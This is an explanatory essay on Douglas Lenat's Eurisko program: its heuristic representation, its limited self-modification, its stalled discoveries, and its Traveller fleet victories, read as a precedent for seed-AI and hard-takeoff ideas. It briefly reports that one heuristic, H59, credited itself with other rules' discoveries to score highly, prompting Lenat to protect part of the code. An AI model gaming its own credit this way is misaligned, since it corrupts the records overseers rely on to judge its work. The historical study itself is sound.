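# Eurisko as a precedent and a warning for self-improving AI

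## What Eurisko was and why it mattered to people planning self-improving AI

Eurisko was a computer program that used rules of thumb to make discoveries, including new rules of thumb. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University and a consultant to the Xerox research center PARC, developed it from the late 1970s into the early 1980s. The name is Greek for "I discover". In 1981 and 1982 Eurisko designed the fleets that won a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. In the late 1990s a small group of people who hoped to build an AI that would rewrite itself until it was far more intelligent than any human saw Eurisko as the nearest thing to a working example. But it was an awkward example, because one of its rules earned a near-perfect score by being credited with other rules' discoveries, and the program stalled after its early successes.

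Such a rule of thumb is called a heuristic. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) first defines it as a piece of knowledge that can suggest plausible actions to take or implausible ones to avoid. The paper then adds that a heuristic must state the situation in which its advice applies, so it needs an if-part (conditions) as well as a then-part (actions). "Compose two operations and study the result" fails this requirement because it applies nearly everywhere and produces an explosion of possibilities. Lenat's usable version adds conditions, including that both operations have already proved valuable and that the outputs of one largely overlap with the inputs of the other. Even then, the advice may be wrong, because a heuristic only improves the odds of success.

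### AM, the program before Eurisko

Lenat came to artificial intelligence from physics and mathematics through a course he took in 1971. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's profile that draws on interviews with Lenat, describes his early Stanford project Beings, in which about a hundred subroutines acted as experts writing a program together. Beings reproduced a well-known thesis program that learned to recognize arches made of blocks. It could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each "expert" only the facts needed for that job. He concluded that knowing the intended result in advance makes the task too easy, and decided to write a program with no predetermined result.

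That program was AM, short for Automated Mathematician, and it became his doctoral dissertation in 1976. Lenat built it to test whether a large collection of heuristics could guide open-ended discovery. He supplied 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and 243 heuristics. Each concept had a record with about twenty named fields, or slots, for such things as examples, generalizations and conjectures. Most slots began empty, and filling them gave AM some 2,000 small tasks to start with. AM kept these tasks on an agenda, ranked by the reasons for doing them. It took a task from the top and ran the heuristics relevant to it, which filled in slots, added tasks to the agenda or defined new concepts.

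Lenat describes one such chain, which began when AM had the task of finding examples of equal sets. One heuristic tested random pairs of sets against the definition of equality, and hardly any passed. A second heuristic suggested looking for a more general version of a concept when more than 90 percent of cases fail, so a third loosened the definition. AM's test for equality was recursive, comparing the first elements of two collections and then whatever remained, and the third heuristic deleted one half of the comparison at a time. One deletion left "has the same first element as", which is of little use, but the other left "has the same length as", which is close to the idea of number. AM went on to natural numbers, arithmetic, prime numbers and the fundamental theorem of arithmetic (every whole number above one factors into primes in exactly one way).

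Mathematicians already knew nearly all of this, and Lenat later conceded that AM had done poorly at finding things new to mankind. He was more troubled that its discoveries became rarer. He tracked the hit rate, the share of newly generated concepts that turn out useful. A concept counted as acceptable only if people already had a name for it and AM had found some nontrivial conjecture about it. Of the first 200 concepts AM defined, 125 were acceptable, a rate of 62.5 percent, although Lenat puts the figure at "about half" elsewhere in the same paper. Of the next 300, 29 were acceptable.

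Lenat's explanation was that AM had moved beyond the concepts its heuristics were written for. When it worked on pairs of neighboring primes, the closest heuristics available were attached to the union of sets, five steps of definition further back. AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. To check the explanation, Lenat added a single heuristic by hand. It rated a conjecture about a concept as more promising when the conjecture involved the operations used to build that concept, which for primes meant multiplication rather than addition. This counted against Goldbach's conjecture, which AM had also reached, because it concerns primes and addition. On the rerun AM produced 27 useful concepts and 220 poor ones, compared with 29 and 271 before. The share of useful concepts had risen by a percentage point or two, and Lenat inferred that a few tens of new heuristics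 would have kept AM at its original rate for the next few hundred concepts. That is a long extrapolation from one added rule, but it set the direction of his next project.

### Heuristics as one more subject

If each new field calls for new heuristics, Lenat had a practical reason to want a program, not a person, to supply them. Expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to problems in their fields, were succeeding at the time, but a major bottleneck in building them was getting specialists to state their rules of thumb. Experts seldom think about such rules explicitly, and textbooks almost never print them.

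Lenat's answer was to have a discovery program study heuristics too. In AM, a concept such as "prime number" was a record with slots, which heuristics could examine, alter and combine. A heuristic could be stored the same way, with slots for its conditions, actions, history of successes and failures, and estimated value. A rule such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalize it" could then apply to multiplication, to another rule, or in principle to itself. Eurisko stores both concepts and heuristics as records called units, each with a score from 0 to 1000, called its Worth, for how valuable it has proved.

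Adding "Heuristics" to AM's list of fields had looked straightforward in 1976, but Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983), the main paper on the program, that he had only just begun to have some success after six years of work. By then he had applied Eurisko to eight task domains: the design of naval fleets, elementary set theory and number theory, programming in LISP, biological evolution, games in general, the design of three-dimensional microchip devices, the discovery of heuristics that help to discover heuristics, and the discovery of new types of slots. In the last two, the subject matter was Eurisko's own way of working, which is why people interested in self-improving AI still read the paper.

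The main dates are few:

- **1976:** Stanford accepts AM as Lenat's dissertation. Lenat conceives Eurisko in the same year.
- **July 1981 and July 1982:** Eurisko's fleets win the Traveller tournament twice, the second time under changed rules.
- **1983:** The journal *Artificial Intelligence* publishes the main paper.
- **1984:** Lenat starts Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, and it becomes his next major undertaking.
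- **August 2023:** Lenat dies. The source code of AM and Eurisko later turns up in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory.

The last entry comes from LessWrong, a discussion site whose reference page on Eurisko also states that no technical specifications came out before Lenat's death. This is wrong, since the 1982 and 1983 papers together fill about a hundred journal pages. The code was harder to get, and around 2000 readers could see it only if they had access to a paper printout.

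### The readers around 2000

Between 1998 and 2001 Eurisko came up repeatedly on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with high hopes for future technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, raised it most insistently; he was writing plans for a self-improving AI. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians' favorite topics as spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future. He also passed on a complaint that there was too little discussion on the list of what to do now. He had just opened his own list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

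More organized efforts soon followed. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and risks to human survival, to February 6, 2000. On July 27 of that year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The group was still a long way from having one in the summer of 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, told SL4 that the first milestone was for the parts to work in isolation and the next was for them to work together to produce a single thought choreographed by the programmers.

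Most of these readers knew Eurisko secondhand. Fehlinger (2001), in *Eurisko and Paranoia TV*, a message to the Extropians list, supposed that Yudkowsky had learned of it from Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*. Broderick (2001) replied that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* also mentions Lenat's early work. Yudkowsky had been looking for Lenat's 1982 article since he was about fourteen. When a copy reached him in December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *EURISKO article obtained*, told the list that Eurisko was the "current record holder in seed AI" and had been since 1982. He added in a follow-up message that the package also held the later Eurisko papers and that he still had to finish reading them. So he formed his high opinion of the program before studying the primary sources. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, repeated that opinion, judging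 Eurisko the best existing example "of any AI".

### Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, defined "seed AI", his own term, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It starts out less intelligent than a human. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent the technology to build more.

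The process in that definition is recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. A program that rewrites its own code to run twice as fast has improved itself, but this isn't recursive unless the extra speed also helps it find the next improvement. A September 1998 message to the Extropians list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, contrasted evolution, which optimizes humans, with a seed AI, which optimizes itself. The message reported finding no example of such self-optimization in nature.

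A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from modest machine ability to far more than human ability, and a soft takeoff is a slow one. In *Re: singularity logic loop*, an exchange with Yudkowsky (2002), a participant recalled the most extreme version that extropians discussed at their Extro5 meeting, in which the AI writes all the remaining software without human guidance in the last few minutes. *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, another message from the 1998 discussion, gives the reason for expecting such an abrupt rise. Each gain in intelligence either yields enough extra efficiency to sustain further gains, or it does not. If every improvement makes possible another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first step, and the system stalls. If every improvement makes possible a slightly larger one, growth continues until something outside the process, such as hardware, limits it. On this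 view, a self-improving program should either accelerate or stall, with little in between, and Eurisko was one of the very few programs anyone could check this prediction against.

### What these readers had to explain

Eurisko attracted people planning self-improving AI because its rules could change its rules. A contributor to the 1998 thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* summarized the program's central insight as "Heuristics which apply to any domain can apply to the domain of heuristics", and so improve themselves. But a program can change its own rules and gain little from it. How much Eurisko gained depends on how often an altered rule was better than the original, and on whether the better rules helped it find the next ones faster or only helped with the task at hand.

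The tournament wins gave Eurisko a credibility that its other results could not, because its opponents at the Traveller tournament were strangers and a games company set the rules. In mathematics, Eurisko scored its own new concepts and a person then inspected them. Lenat had never played Traveller before he entered, but he chose the domain, typed in its concepts, and reviewed the output every morning while the program was preparing. It is unclear how much of the victory was the program's, and whether it came from learned heuristics or from simulating thousands of battles. It is also unclear how far success at designing imaginary warships carries over to other tasks.

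Lenat had already reported in 1983 that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and within a year or so he was working on Cyc. If Eurisko could improve its own means of discovery, it is unclear why its discoveries ran out. The cause might be particular to Eurisko, such as how it represented heuristics, how little it knew, or the computers of the time. Or it might be self-improvement as such, in which case a seed AI would run down too. People disagreed about this from the start. Another participant in the 1998 thread objected that people who cited Eurisko as a big win were ignoring the lesson Lenat himself had drawn from it.

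## How Eurisko's heuristics changed other heuristics

A rule can improve another rule only if it can read the other rule, take it apart and put it back together in working order. AM's heuristics did not allow this because they were what Lenat describes as "opaque lumps of LISP code", which AM could run but not inspect. AM and Eurisko were both written in Lisp, which stores a program as a list, so one Lisp program can easily edit another. But the edited program may not do anything sensible, and much of the six years' work on Eurisko went into finding a way to write heuristics that would still work after being edited.

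### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko's units are divided into slots, as AM's records were. On June 4, 1981, a month before the first Traveller tournament, Lenat typed in a unit for a weapon called the energy gun. Some of its slots, as they stood after Eurisko had worked with it, were these:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | Classes the gun belongs to |
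| Generalizations | Anything, Weapon | Broader concepts |
| Worth | 100 (at first 500) | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 (at first 500) | How useful this record has been to Eurisko |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons examined, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who entered the record |

The unit has separate scores for the gun (Worth) and for the record about the gun (MyWorth). Worth fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles because a ship could buy enough armor to make energy guns harmless. Nearly all ships soon did, and fleets that relied on the guns lost. MyWorth fell because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, with little result. Slots that begin with "My" describe the record as part of a computer program. A heuristic can use them to look for patterns in Eurisko's own work, such as whether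 the units created by a certain rule tend to turn out badly.

Most slots contain the names of other units. A new fact about weapons in general goes into the unit for weapon types, and the energy gun inherits it the next time a rule looks it up. Each kind of slot also has its own unit. The unit for IsA has a Worth of 600 and lists Examples as its inverse, so when Eurisko adds an entry to one of these slots, it adds the matching entry to the other. Some slots store no value, so Eurisko computes it from other slots when needed. A heuristic can retrieve the value either way, so Lenat or the program could reorganize the records without breaking the rules that used them.

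Heuristics have units of the same design. Lenat prints one named Generalize-rare-predicate, a rule for finding looser versions of tests that things seldom pass. Its condition slots require that the test succeed less than 5 percent of the time and that at least 10 seconds of processor time be available. Its action slots add a task to the agenda, lower the Worth of the test by 10 percent, halve the Worth of any narrower versions and raise the Worth of broader ones by 20 percent. Other slots record an average running time of 9.4 seconds, one good result (turning equality of sets into "has the same length as") and one bad one ("has the same first element as"). Both results came from AM's loosening of its equality test. The heuristic also had its own Worth of 600, which could be changed by any rule that adjusted the Worth of a mathematical operation.

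### Three nested loops

Eurisko repeats one cycle at three scales: it selects something, works on it, and then reviews what happened.

Eurisko's outermost loop selects a topic, such as games or number theory, from a set that initially had eight. Each topic has its own agenda of tasks, whereas AM had a single agenda for everything. Lenat wanted the program to stay with a topic after the easy results ran out, because research in a field tends to slow down and then pick up again after an unexpected find. A program that moved on at every lull would make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Eurisko spent from minutes to, rarely, days of processor time on a topic before switching. When a rule proposes a task, Eurisko follows links from the task's concept to broader concepts until it reaches a topic, then adds the task to that topic's agenda. A task about palindromes goes on the agendas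 for both number theory and aesthetics, because palindromes are both numbers and symmetric constructions.

Within a topic, Eurisko selects a task by its rating, which is based on the reasons for doing it. Those reasons can become outdated while the task waits, so Eurisko rechecks them for the top task before starting it. If the rating has dropped below the next task's, Eurisko returns the task to the list and checks the new top task. It doesn't need to recheck the others, because a waiting task's rating almost never rises.

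The innermost loop selects heuristics for the task. Eurisko searches only those listed in the unit for the task's concept or in the units for that concept's generalizations, which keeps the number small. Each heuristic has a quick test of whether it might be relevant, in a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, and a slower, more thorough test in IfTrulyRelevant. If both succeed, Eurisko carries out the actions in the heuristic's Then slots. Other things being equal, it gives priority to more specific heuristics and to those with higher Worth.

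Eurisko's reviews are longer for larger pieces of work. After running a heuristic, it records only the time and memory used and the units created. After a task, it counts how many heuristics succeeded and assesses whether the task deserves another attempt. A failed task usually returns to the agenda along with new tasks that might make it possible. Heuristics that change other heuristics need these records. For example, "generalize whatever has often succeeded" requires a count of successes.

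### Why rules about rules needed nothing extra

The loops work the same way whether the concept is a number, a weapon or a heuristic. In a December 1980 memo, Lenat called it "a nontrivial assumption" that a single control loop could manage both the use of knowledge and the search for new knowledge, including heuristics, but he made the assumption anyway. A separate layer of rules about rules would have needed its own interpreter, and perhaps another layer to improve that.

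One of Lenat's examples is a heuristic that lowers the Worth of anything whose results have always been numerous and worthless. It can mark down a mathematical operation, such as composing two functions. It can also mark down another heuristic, such as "draw a diagram", if diagrams have never helped.

Other heuristics write new ones. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), the companion to the main Eurisko paper, describes a general rule that Eurisko found for records in which two slots can hold the same type of value. The rule writes a heuristic that recommends studying the cases where the two values are equal. Applied to the slots for a function's two inputs, it produced the advice to study what happens when both inputs are the same, which leads from addition to doubling and from multiplication to squaring. Applied to the slots for an input and the output, it produced the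 advice to look for fixed points, values that a function leaves unchanged. These are good heuristics, but Lenat had already put the advice about equal inputs into AM by hand.

By the time of the 1982 paper, people had written 25 heuristics about heuristics for Eurisko, and the program had generated more than 300. Lenat does not say how many of those were good.

Lenat had avoided distinguishing rules that can operate on other rules from the rest, but Eurisko eventually defined a category for them. It kept the category after its records showed that such rules take much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat found this unfortunate for his philosophy but easy to explain. The program may need only a few calculations to test a new number concept, but it has to try out a new heuristic, and each trial can mean creating and testing a dozen concepts. Improving heuristics therefore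 took roughly ten times as long as ordinary discovery, even when it went well.

### The H12 case

Lenat gives one full example in which Eurisko changed a heuristic, number 12 (H12), found that the change was a mistake, and learned from it. He does not give H12's content, but the example can be understood without it.

H12 had run successfully many times. Under another heuristic, an operation that has often succeeded is worth trying to generalize. Heuristics count as operations, so this rule added a task to the agenda to find generalizations of H12. When the task reached the top, several heuristics provided ways to do it. One of them replaced the AND joining the parts of H12's quick relevance test with OR, so that any one part was enough, where before every part had to hold. This created a new heuristic, H12′, with its own unit.

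This is formally a correct generalization, because the new quick test succeeds whenever the old one does and in other cases too. But H12′ still had to pass the thorough test, which had not changed. According to the records, H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the thorough test no more often. The quick test was not noticeably faster either. The change only sent more cases to the slower thorough test, where they failed, so Eurisko deleted H12′.

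Eurisko then wrote several heuristics, any of which would have prevented H12′ from surviving if it had existed earlier. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's condition, another generalizing a heuristic's quick relevance test, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. A single failure was not enough to determine which rule was right, and the broader ones would also have blocked good changes. Eurisko therefore followed each rule only with some probability and recorded how well it worked. The ban on replacing AND with OR and a variant of the rule about quick relevance tests became permanent.

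Lenat's 1982 paper gives a different version, involving H13, a rule that proposes narrower versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. Its quick test checked that the task was to specialize a concept and that the slot to change had not yet been chosen. Eurisko replaced the "and" joining these conditions with an operator that kept only the first. The altered rule now fired even when a slot had been chosen, and it produced so many new tasks, and then new concepts, that another heuristic responded by destroying it. In this account too, Eurisko ended up with a rule against replacing "and" in a heuristic's conditions. Lenat doesn't say whether these were two events or one event told twice. The mutation was more dangerous in this version, because the altered H13 could have overwhelmed the program, whereas H12′ only wasted a little time.

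According to the 1982 paper, Eurisko wrote its new rule "using preexisting templates". It had patterns for turning a failure into a prohibition and filled in the details of the change that had failed, so it did not reason from scratch about what had gone wrong. Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which fairly describes this one.

### Did better heuristics help to find better heuristics?

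A rule that forbids one bad edit is a small gain, but Lenat reports one experiment that measured whether such rules make the next search for heuristics more productive. H13, the rule for specializing whatever is only occasionally useful, was only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied H13 to H13 and generated 298 variants. Lenat then restarted the program with the four new heuristics that Eurisko had given the highest Worth. One was the ban on replacing "and". Two were narrower versions of H13, one limited to changing slots that define a concept and the other to changing slots with high Worth. The fourth removed new concepts that matched an old one in every defining slot.

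| Variants of H13 | First run | Rerun |
|---|---:|---:|
| More specialized and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Looked more specialized but behaved the same | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often and did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| So narrow that they would never fire | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The rerun took 75 tasks instead of 500, and 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. The share of the output that was potentially useful rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. This is the clearest evidence in the Eurisko papers of recursive self-improvement, because heuristics the program had written made its search for heuristics about four times as fast.

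But the rerun found only as many useful heuristics as the first run had, though with less waste. It was also a second attempt at the same problem, using rules distilled from the first, so it is weak evidence of how those rules would do on a new problem. The four harmful variants survived, and Lenat would have had to write more rules by hand to remove any of them. He describes only one round of this kind, so it is unclear whether another would have reduced the waste further.

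### From sixty lines of code to three

None of this worked in 1976, when Lenat first let AM's heuristics operate on each other. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he writes. It took him about three years to consider that the cause might be the way he had written the heuristics down.

AM's success with mathematics had hidden the problem. Each concept in AM had a short Lisp definition that tested whether something was an example of it. The two-line definition of "set of sets" checks that the thing is a set and that every element of it is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a good concept. Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that short edits to short definitions often give something meaningful. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp programs, many of which happened to correspond to mathematical concepts.

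Eurisko's editing operations suited two-line definitions but worked poorly on its early heuristics. Each heuristic had a unit, but only two of its slots, IF and THEN, had any effect, and each of these held a large block of code, often more than a page long. An edit therefore made an arbitrary change somewhere in the middle of a page, and the resulting rule was usually useless or worse.

To fix this, Lenat broke up the blocks by looking through the IF and THEN code for things that many heuristics had in common. Many printed a message near the end, for example, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing instructions there, leaving out the details that all of them shared. He did the same for one category of test or action after another until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average length of the code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations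 began to produce a high proportion of good heuristics.

Besides being small, a slot lets the program predict what kind of code it contains. The slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, contains only a series of calls that create units, usually by copying an existing unit with some changes, and it should take about 10 seconds per unit. An edit that follows this pattern has a reasonable chance of producing working code. In effect, Lenat had designed a language for heuristics in which small changes in wording tended to produce sensible changes in meaning, as they already did for mathematics in Lisp.

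With enough slots, a whole heuristic can be stored as one word. Lenat's example uses two slots. DefinedUsing lists what a concept was built from, so the unit for prime numbers has "divisors of" there. GoodConjecUnits lists the concepts that interesting conjectures connect to that concept. A general heuristic compared the two slots across many units and found that entries in DefinedUsing usually appeared in GoodConjecUnits as well. It then added the name GoodConjecUnits to a list in the unit for DefinedUsing, marking it as the broader slot. That entry works as a rule to expect interesting conjectures linking a new concept to any concept used to define it, and Eurisko looked for such conjectures from then on.

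The original AM had no such reason to favor conjectures about primes and multiplication over Goldbach's conjecture. Lenat introduces the example by asking how a program could discover a heuristic that supplies one. It is hard to tell how far he steered the program toward the answer. He had objected to his own early Beings program because it worked toward a result he knew in advance.

Eurisko also created slots. In microchip design, the Parts slot became overloaded because some devices had hundreds of parts. Eurisko had one heuristic for splitting any slot whose lists were three times as long as average, and another for dividing the entries. Lenat reports that it replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. On average, the program defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, but a long run on mathematics yielded 7 useful kinds of slot and 11 valuable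 heuristics.

Without new slots, the code in the old ones would grow long again as Eurisko entered new fields, and edits would again fail. Lenat considered adding slots one of the most important things the program could do in the long run, but it rarely did so. The original breakup of IF and THEN, which made the rest possible, seems to have been mostly his own work.

### Eurisko's changes to its own code

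The boldest use of the method was on Eurisko's own Lisp code. Lenat wanted a unit for every function in the program and every Lisp function it called, but he made units for only about 200 common Lisp functions and half of Eurisko's own.

The Lisp function EQ tests whether two things are the same object in the computer's memory, while EQUAL tests whether they have the same structure, as two separate copies of a list do. EQ is very fast, and EQUAL can take longer. Eurisko was not given the relationship between the two, but it collected examples of each and correctly conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL. It then used a heuristic to propose speeding up EQUAL by trying EQ first. A well-written EQUAL already does this, so Lenat was surprised when the change made a difference. The difference exposed a small bug in the version of Lisp he was using, which was fixed at once.

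Eurisko later replaced EQUAL with EQ in some parts of its own code, and EQ with EQUAL in others. Most switches to EQUAL were useless, and most switches to EQ introduced bugs, because two copies of a list no longer counted as the same. Occasionally a switch improved the code. Eurisko derived a heuristic from this experience that any Lisp programmer would accept, "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time", but it is hard to know when you can.

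Eurisko next examined the cases in which the two functions disagree. It then took everything else and arrived at the concept of an atom, Lisp's term for an indivisible item such as a symbol. It began overwriting atoms' data, which wrecked the Lisp system it was running in. Lenat compares this with what humanity did after discovering atoms, and says it was hard to prevent. He was more impressed by another concept that came out of these accidents, a class of functions that are fast but dangerous.

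Eurisko tried to generalize some Lisp tests by deleting one of the parts joined by AND, and often got errors. In Lisp, AND sometimes joins independent conditions. At other times, the program should check the second part only if the first holds, because otherwise the second may make no sense, as in "this is a list, and its first element is 3". Eurisko wrote a heuristic that distinguishes the two uses.

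Lenat recounts one such error that turned out better. Eurisko deleted the part of a test that stopped it from looking past the edge of a microchip layout, so it treated cells on the right edge as neighbors of cells on the left. With this bug, it found a remarkably small design for a memory cell, which would work if built on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

Lucky bugs were the exception, he observes, because large programs consist of thousands of parts that a programmer has carefully fitted together, and most small changes have either no effect or an enormous and usually catastrophic one. Eurisko succeeded at changing code only where the code was already stored in units, in short pieces whose slots made their purpose clear. So it could change only about as much of itself as Lenat had rewritten in that form.

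### New concepts, new heuristics, new architecture

Eurisko improved some parts of itself more than others. Like AM, it found new concepts. It also found new heuristics, which AM could not do, though many were narrow variants of rules it already had or prohibitions learned from a particular failure. The new slots were a deeper change, because they altered the language in which later heuristics would be written.

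A new architecture would mean changes to the loops by which Eurisko selects tasks, runs rules and assigns credit afterwards. Lenat designed the program to allow this, giving one unit to the general cycle of selecting, executing and reviewing and one to each of the three loops derived from it. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), an unfinished draft by a co-developer of the language underlying Eurisko, explains how easy such a change would be. To make the program take the least promising task on an agenda instead of the most promising, one would find the unit that picks the next task and reverse a "less than" sign.

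But in March 1981, Greiner wrote that the user was still responsible for "almost all of the significant changes", though he expected Eurisko to start improving itself this way soon. The draft's section on how the program's introspection could lead to its improvement contains only a one-line note saying what to put there.

About a year and a half later, Lenat reported that letting the program modify its control code, the original reason for representing that code in units, "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. An edit to a heuristic can be tried on a few tasks and withdrawn, as H12′ was, but a faulty edit to the main loop can disable the code that would have detected it.

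Lenat did find other uses for having the loops in units. Eurisko could explain to a user what it was doing, and it could detect some infinite loops from unusual running times. It caught many newly written heuristics whose quick relevance test was slower than the thorough one. It could also choose a rule interpreter to suit the task and occasionally assemble a new one, but Lenat gives no example of a lasting gain from this.

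Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of seed AI requires a program that can rewrite both its source code and its architecture. Eurisko rewrote small parts of its code with occasional success but never improved its architecture. Lenat also limited its access to its own workings. After one heuristic, H59, credited itself with other rules' discoveries, he put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

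## How Eurisko designed the winning Traveller fleets

In June 1981 Lenat set Eurisko to design a fleet of spaceships for the Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest for players of Traveller. The game's publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran the contest over the July 4 weekend at Origins, a wargaming convention held that year in San Mateo, California. Entrants spent an imaginary trillion credits on warships before they arrived, then fought one-on-one battles. A player was eliminated after one loss and needed six wins to take the title.

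The rules filled about 200 pages across three softbound books. An entrant first designed individual ships, trading armor against speed and fuel against weapons, and then combined them into a fleet that had to meet further conditions. For example, ships that could take on and process fuel had to account for at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel tonnage. Players had little to decide during battle. Housman (1982), who ran some of the tournament play, complained in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* that tactics amounted to arranging ships in two lines, with hardly any variation allowed, and proposed changes for the next season. Lenat also calls most of the battles tactically trivial, since the better design nearly always won.

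Designing the fleet was much harder. Each ship had about 50 parameters, most with about 10 possible values, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. That makes about 10⁵⁰ conceivable ships and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ conceivable fleets, before excluding those that break the rules. No computer could try them all, and a random sample would consist almost entirely of bad fleets. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under given constraints, and arrived at a fleet of about 20 giant ships. Most entrants had independently designed much the same fleet.

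Lenat describes the winner of the San Mateo contest as the top-ranked player in the United States, and later accounts refer to a national champion. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post about the contest, lists three national tournaments in 1981, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin. Each had a different winner and there was no play-off, so Eurisko's fleet won one of the three.

### From twenty giants to a swarm

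Lenat typed in 146 concepts, each about half a page long. Most described equipment and damage, such as meson guns, fuel hits, or what happens to a ship that loses part of its crew. Two were the activities of playing a game and running a simulation. He also added three heuristics for managing simulated battles, which checked whether a battle was over, projected its outcome, and detected battles that would never end. Eurisko could declare one side the winner if the balance of strength kept shifting toward it, or call a draw if nothing changed for several rounds.

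Eurisko began designing fleets without an explicit command to do so. One of the new units, for playing a Traveller fleet battle, had no examples, so a general heuristic added a task to find some. Lenat pointed the cursor at the Games topic, and Eurisko reached the task after examining the difference between games and two-person games. A battle needs two fleets, so finding examples meant designing fleets and making them fight.

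Lenat started Eurisko with the conventional design of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armored, with some small weapons and one enormous "spinal" gun. Eurisko then changed the number of ships, their size and their weapons, randomly at first, and threw out fleets that broke the game's rules before simulating any battles.

After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets, which were often details of particular ships. It then wrote several general rules, each of which would have favored the winner. For example, if the winner had more armor and fewer lasers, either difference could be the basis for a rule. Eurisko checked the candidate rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one fit the records, it built new fleets, each of which followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The rules that passed these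 tests then limited later mutations, so the search became less random over time.

When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat, then tried a very different fleet. Lenat compares this to a search that has reached a local maximum, where no small change is an improvement. He says the process used no new technique for learning from examples. He credits the slots in which Eurisko recorded its rules, because they suited rules about designing Traveller ships.

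Eurisko soon found that more ships, smaller ships and more armor were generally better. Agility fell from one generation to the next as Eurisko traded it for heavier armor. Eurisko also produced a rule that a weapon useless at one range is not worth buying in quantity. It based this rule on the fact that energy guns could not hit anything at long range, although they were actually losing battles because armor stopped them. Lenat thought the rule was a good one anyway.

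Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. Each took between 2 and 30 minutes. By the fall of 1982 Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on Traveller, which is about eight minutes per battle if Johnson's figure is right. For a while Traveller took up so much of the Games agenda that Eurisko split it off into a separate agenda. Days later, when ideas for fleets ran out, Eurisko merged the two agendas again.

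### Ninety-six ships, most of them rocks

The fleet that Lenat took to San Mateo had 96 ships in six classes, as *Note to Self* lists them:

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Purpose |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Main battle line, with heavy armor and small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tenders to bring other ships to the battle |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Unclear |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Killing enemy "lifeboats" with one huge accelerator gun |
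| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | "Lifeboats", too agile to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Unclear |

The ships of the main class were hollowed-out asteroids, which the rules made cheap to build. A player in *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a discussion started by doomhunk, said these hulls also came with six extra points of armor. The ships' nuclear missiles had no weight, cost nothing and never ran out. Spinal guns weren't worth their price because combat damage reduced their power too quickly. Housman listed the missiles and the guns among the faults in the rules, and called the missiles "easily the greatest" problem.

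Eurisko condensed much of what it learned into a "nearly extreme" heuristic: the right choice in designing a Traveller fleet is almost always just short of an extreme. The main ships had Agility 2, slightly above the minimum. They carried one of each small weapon, where a human designer would have chosen none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100.

It isn't clear where the limit of 100 ships came from. In *Eurisko and TCS*, another players' discussion, a player quoted the printed rules for 1981, which allowed 200 pilots, while *Note to Self* gives 100.

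### A typical battle

Lenat gives the course of a typical battle against a conventional fleet:

| Point in the battle | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

One more exchange finished the opponent, although it had sunk more ships than it lost at every stage. In the first exchange, each of the opponent's giant ships sank three quarters of a ship on average, while each of Eurisko's ships sank about a twentieth, so each giant was about 14 times as effective.

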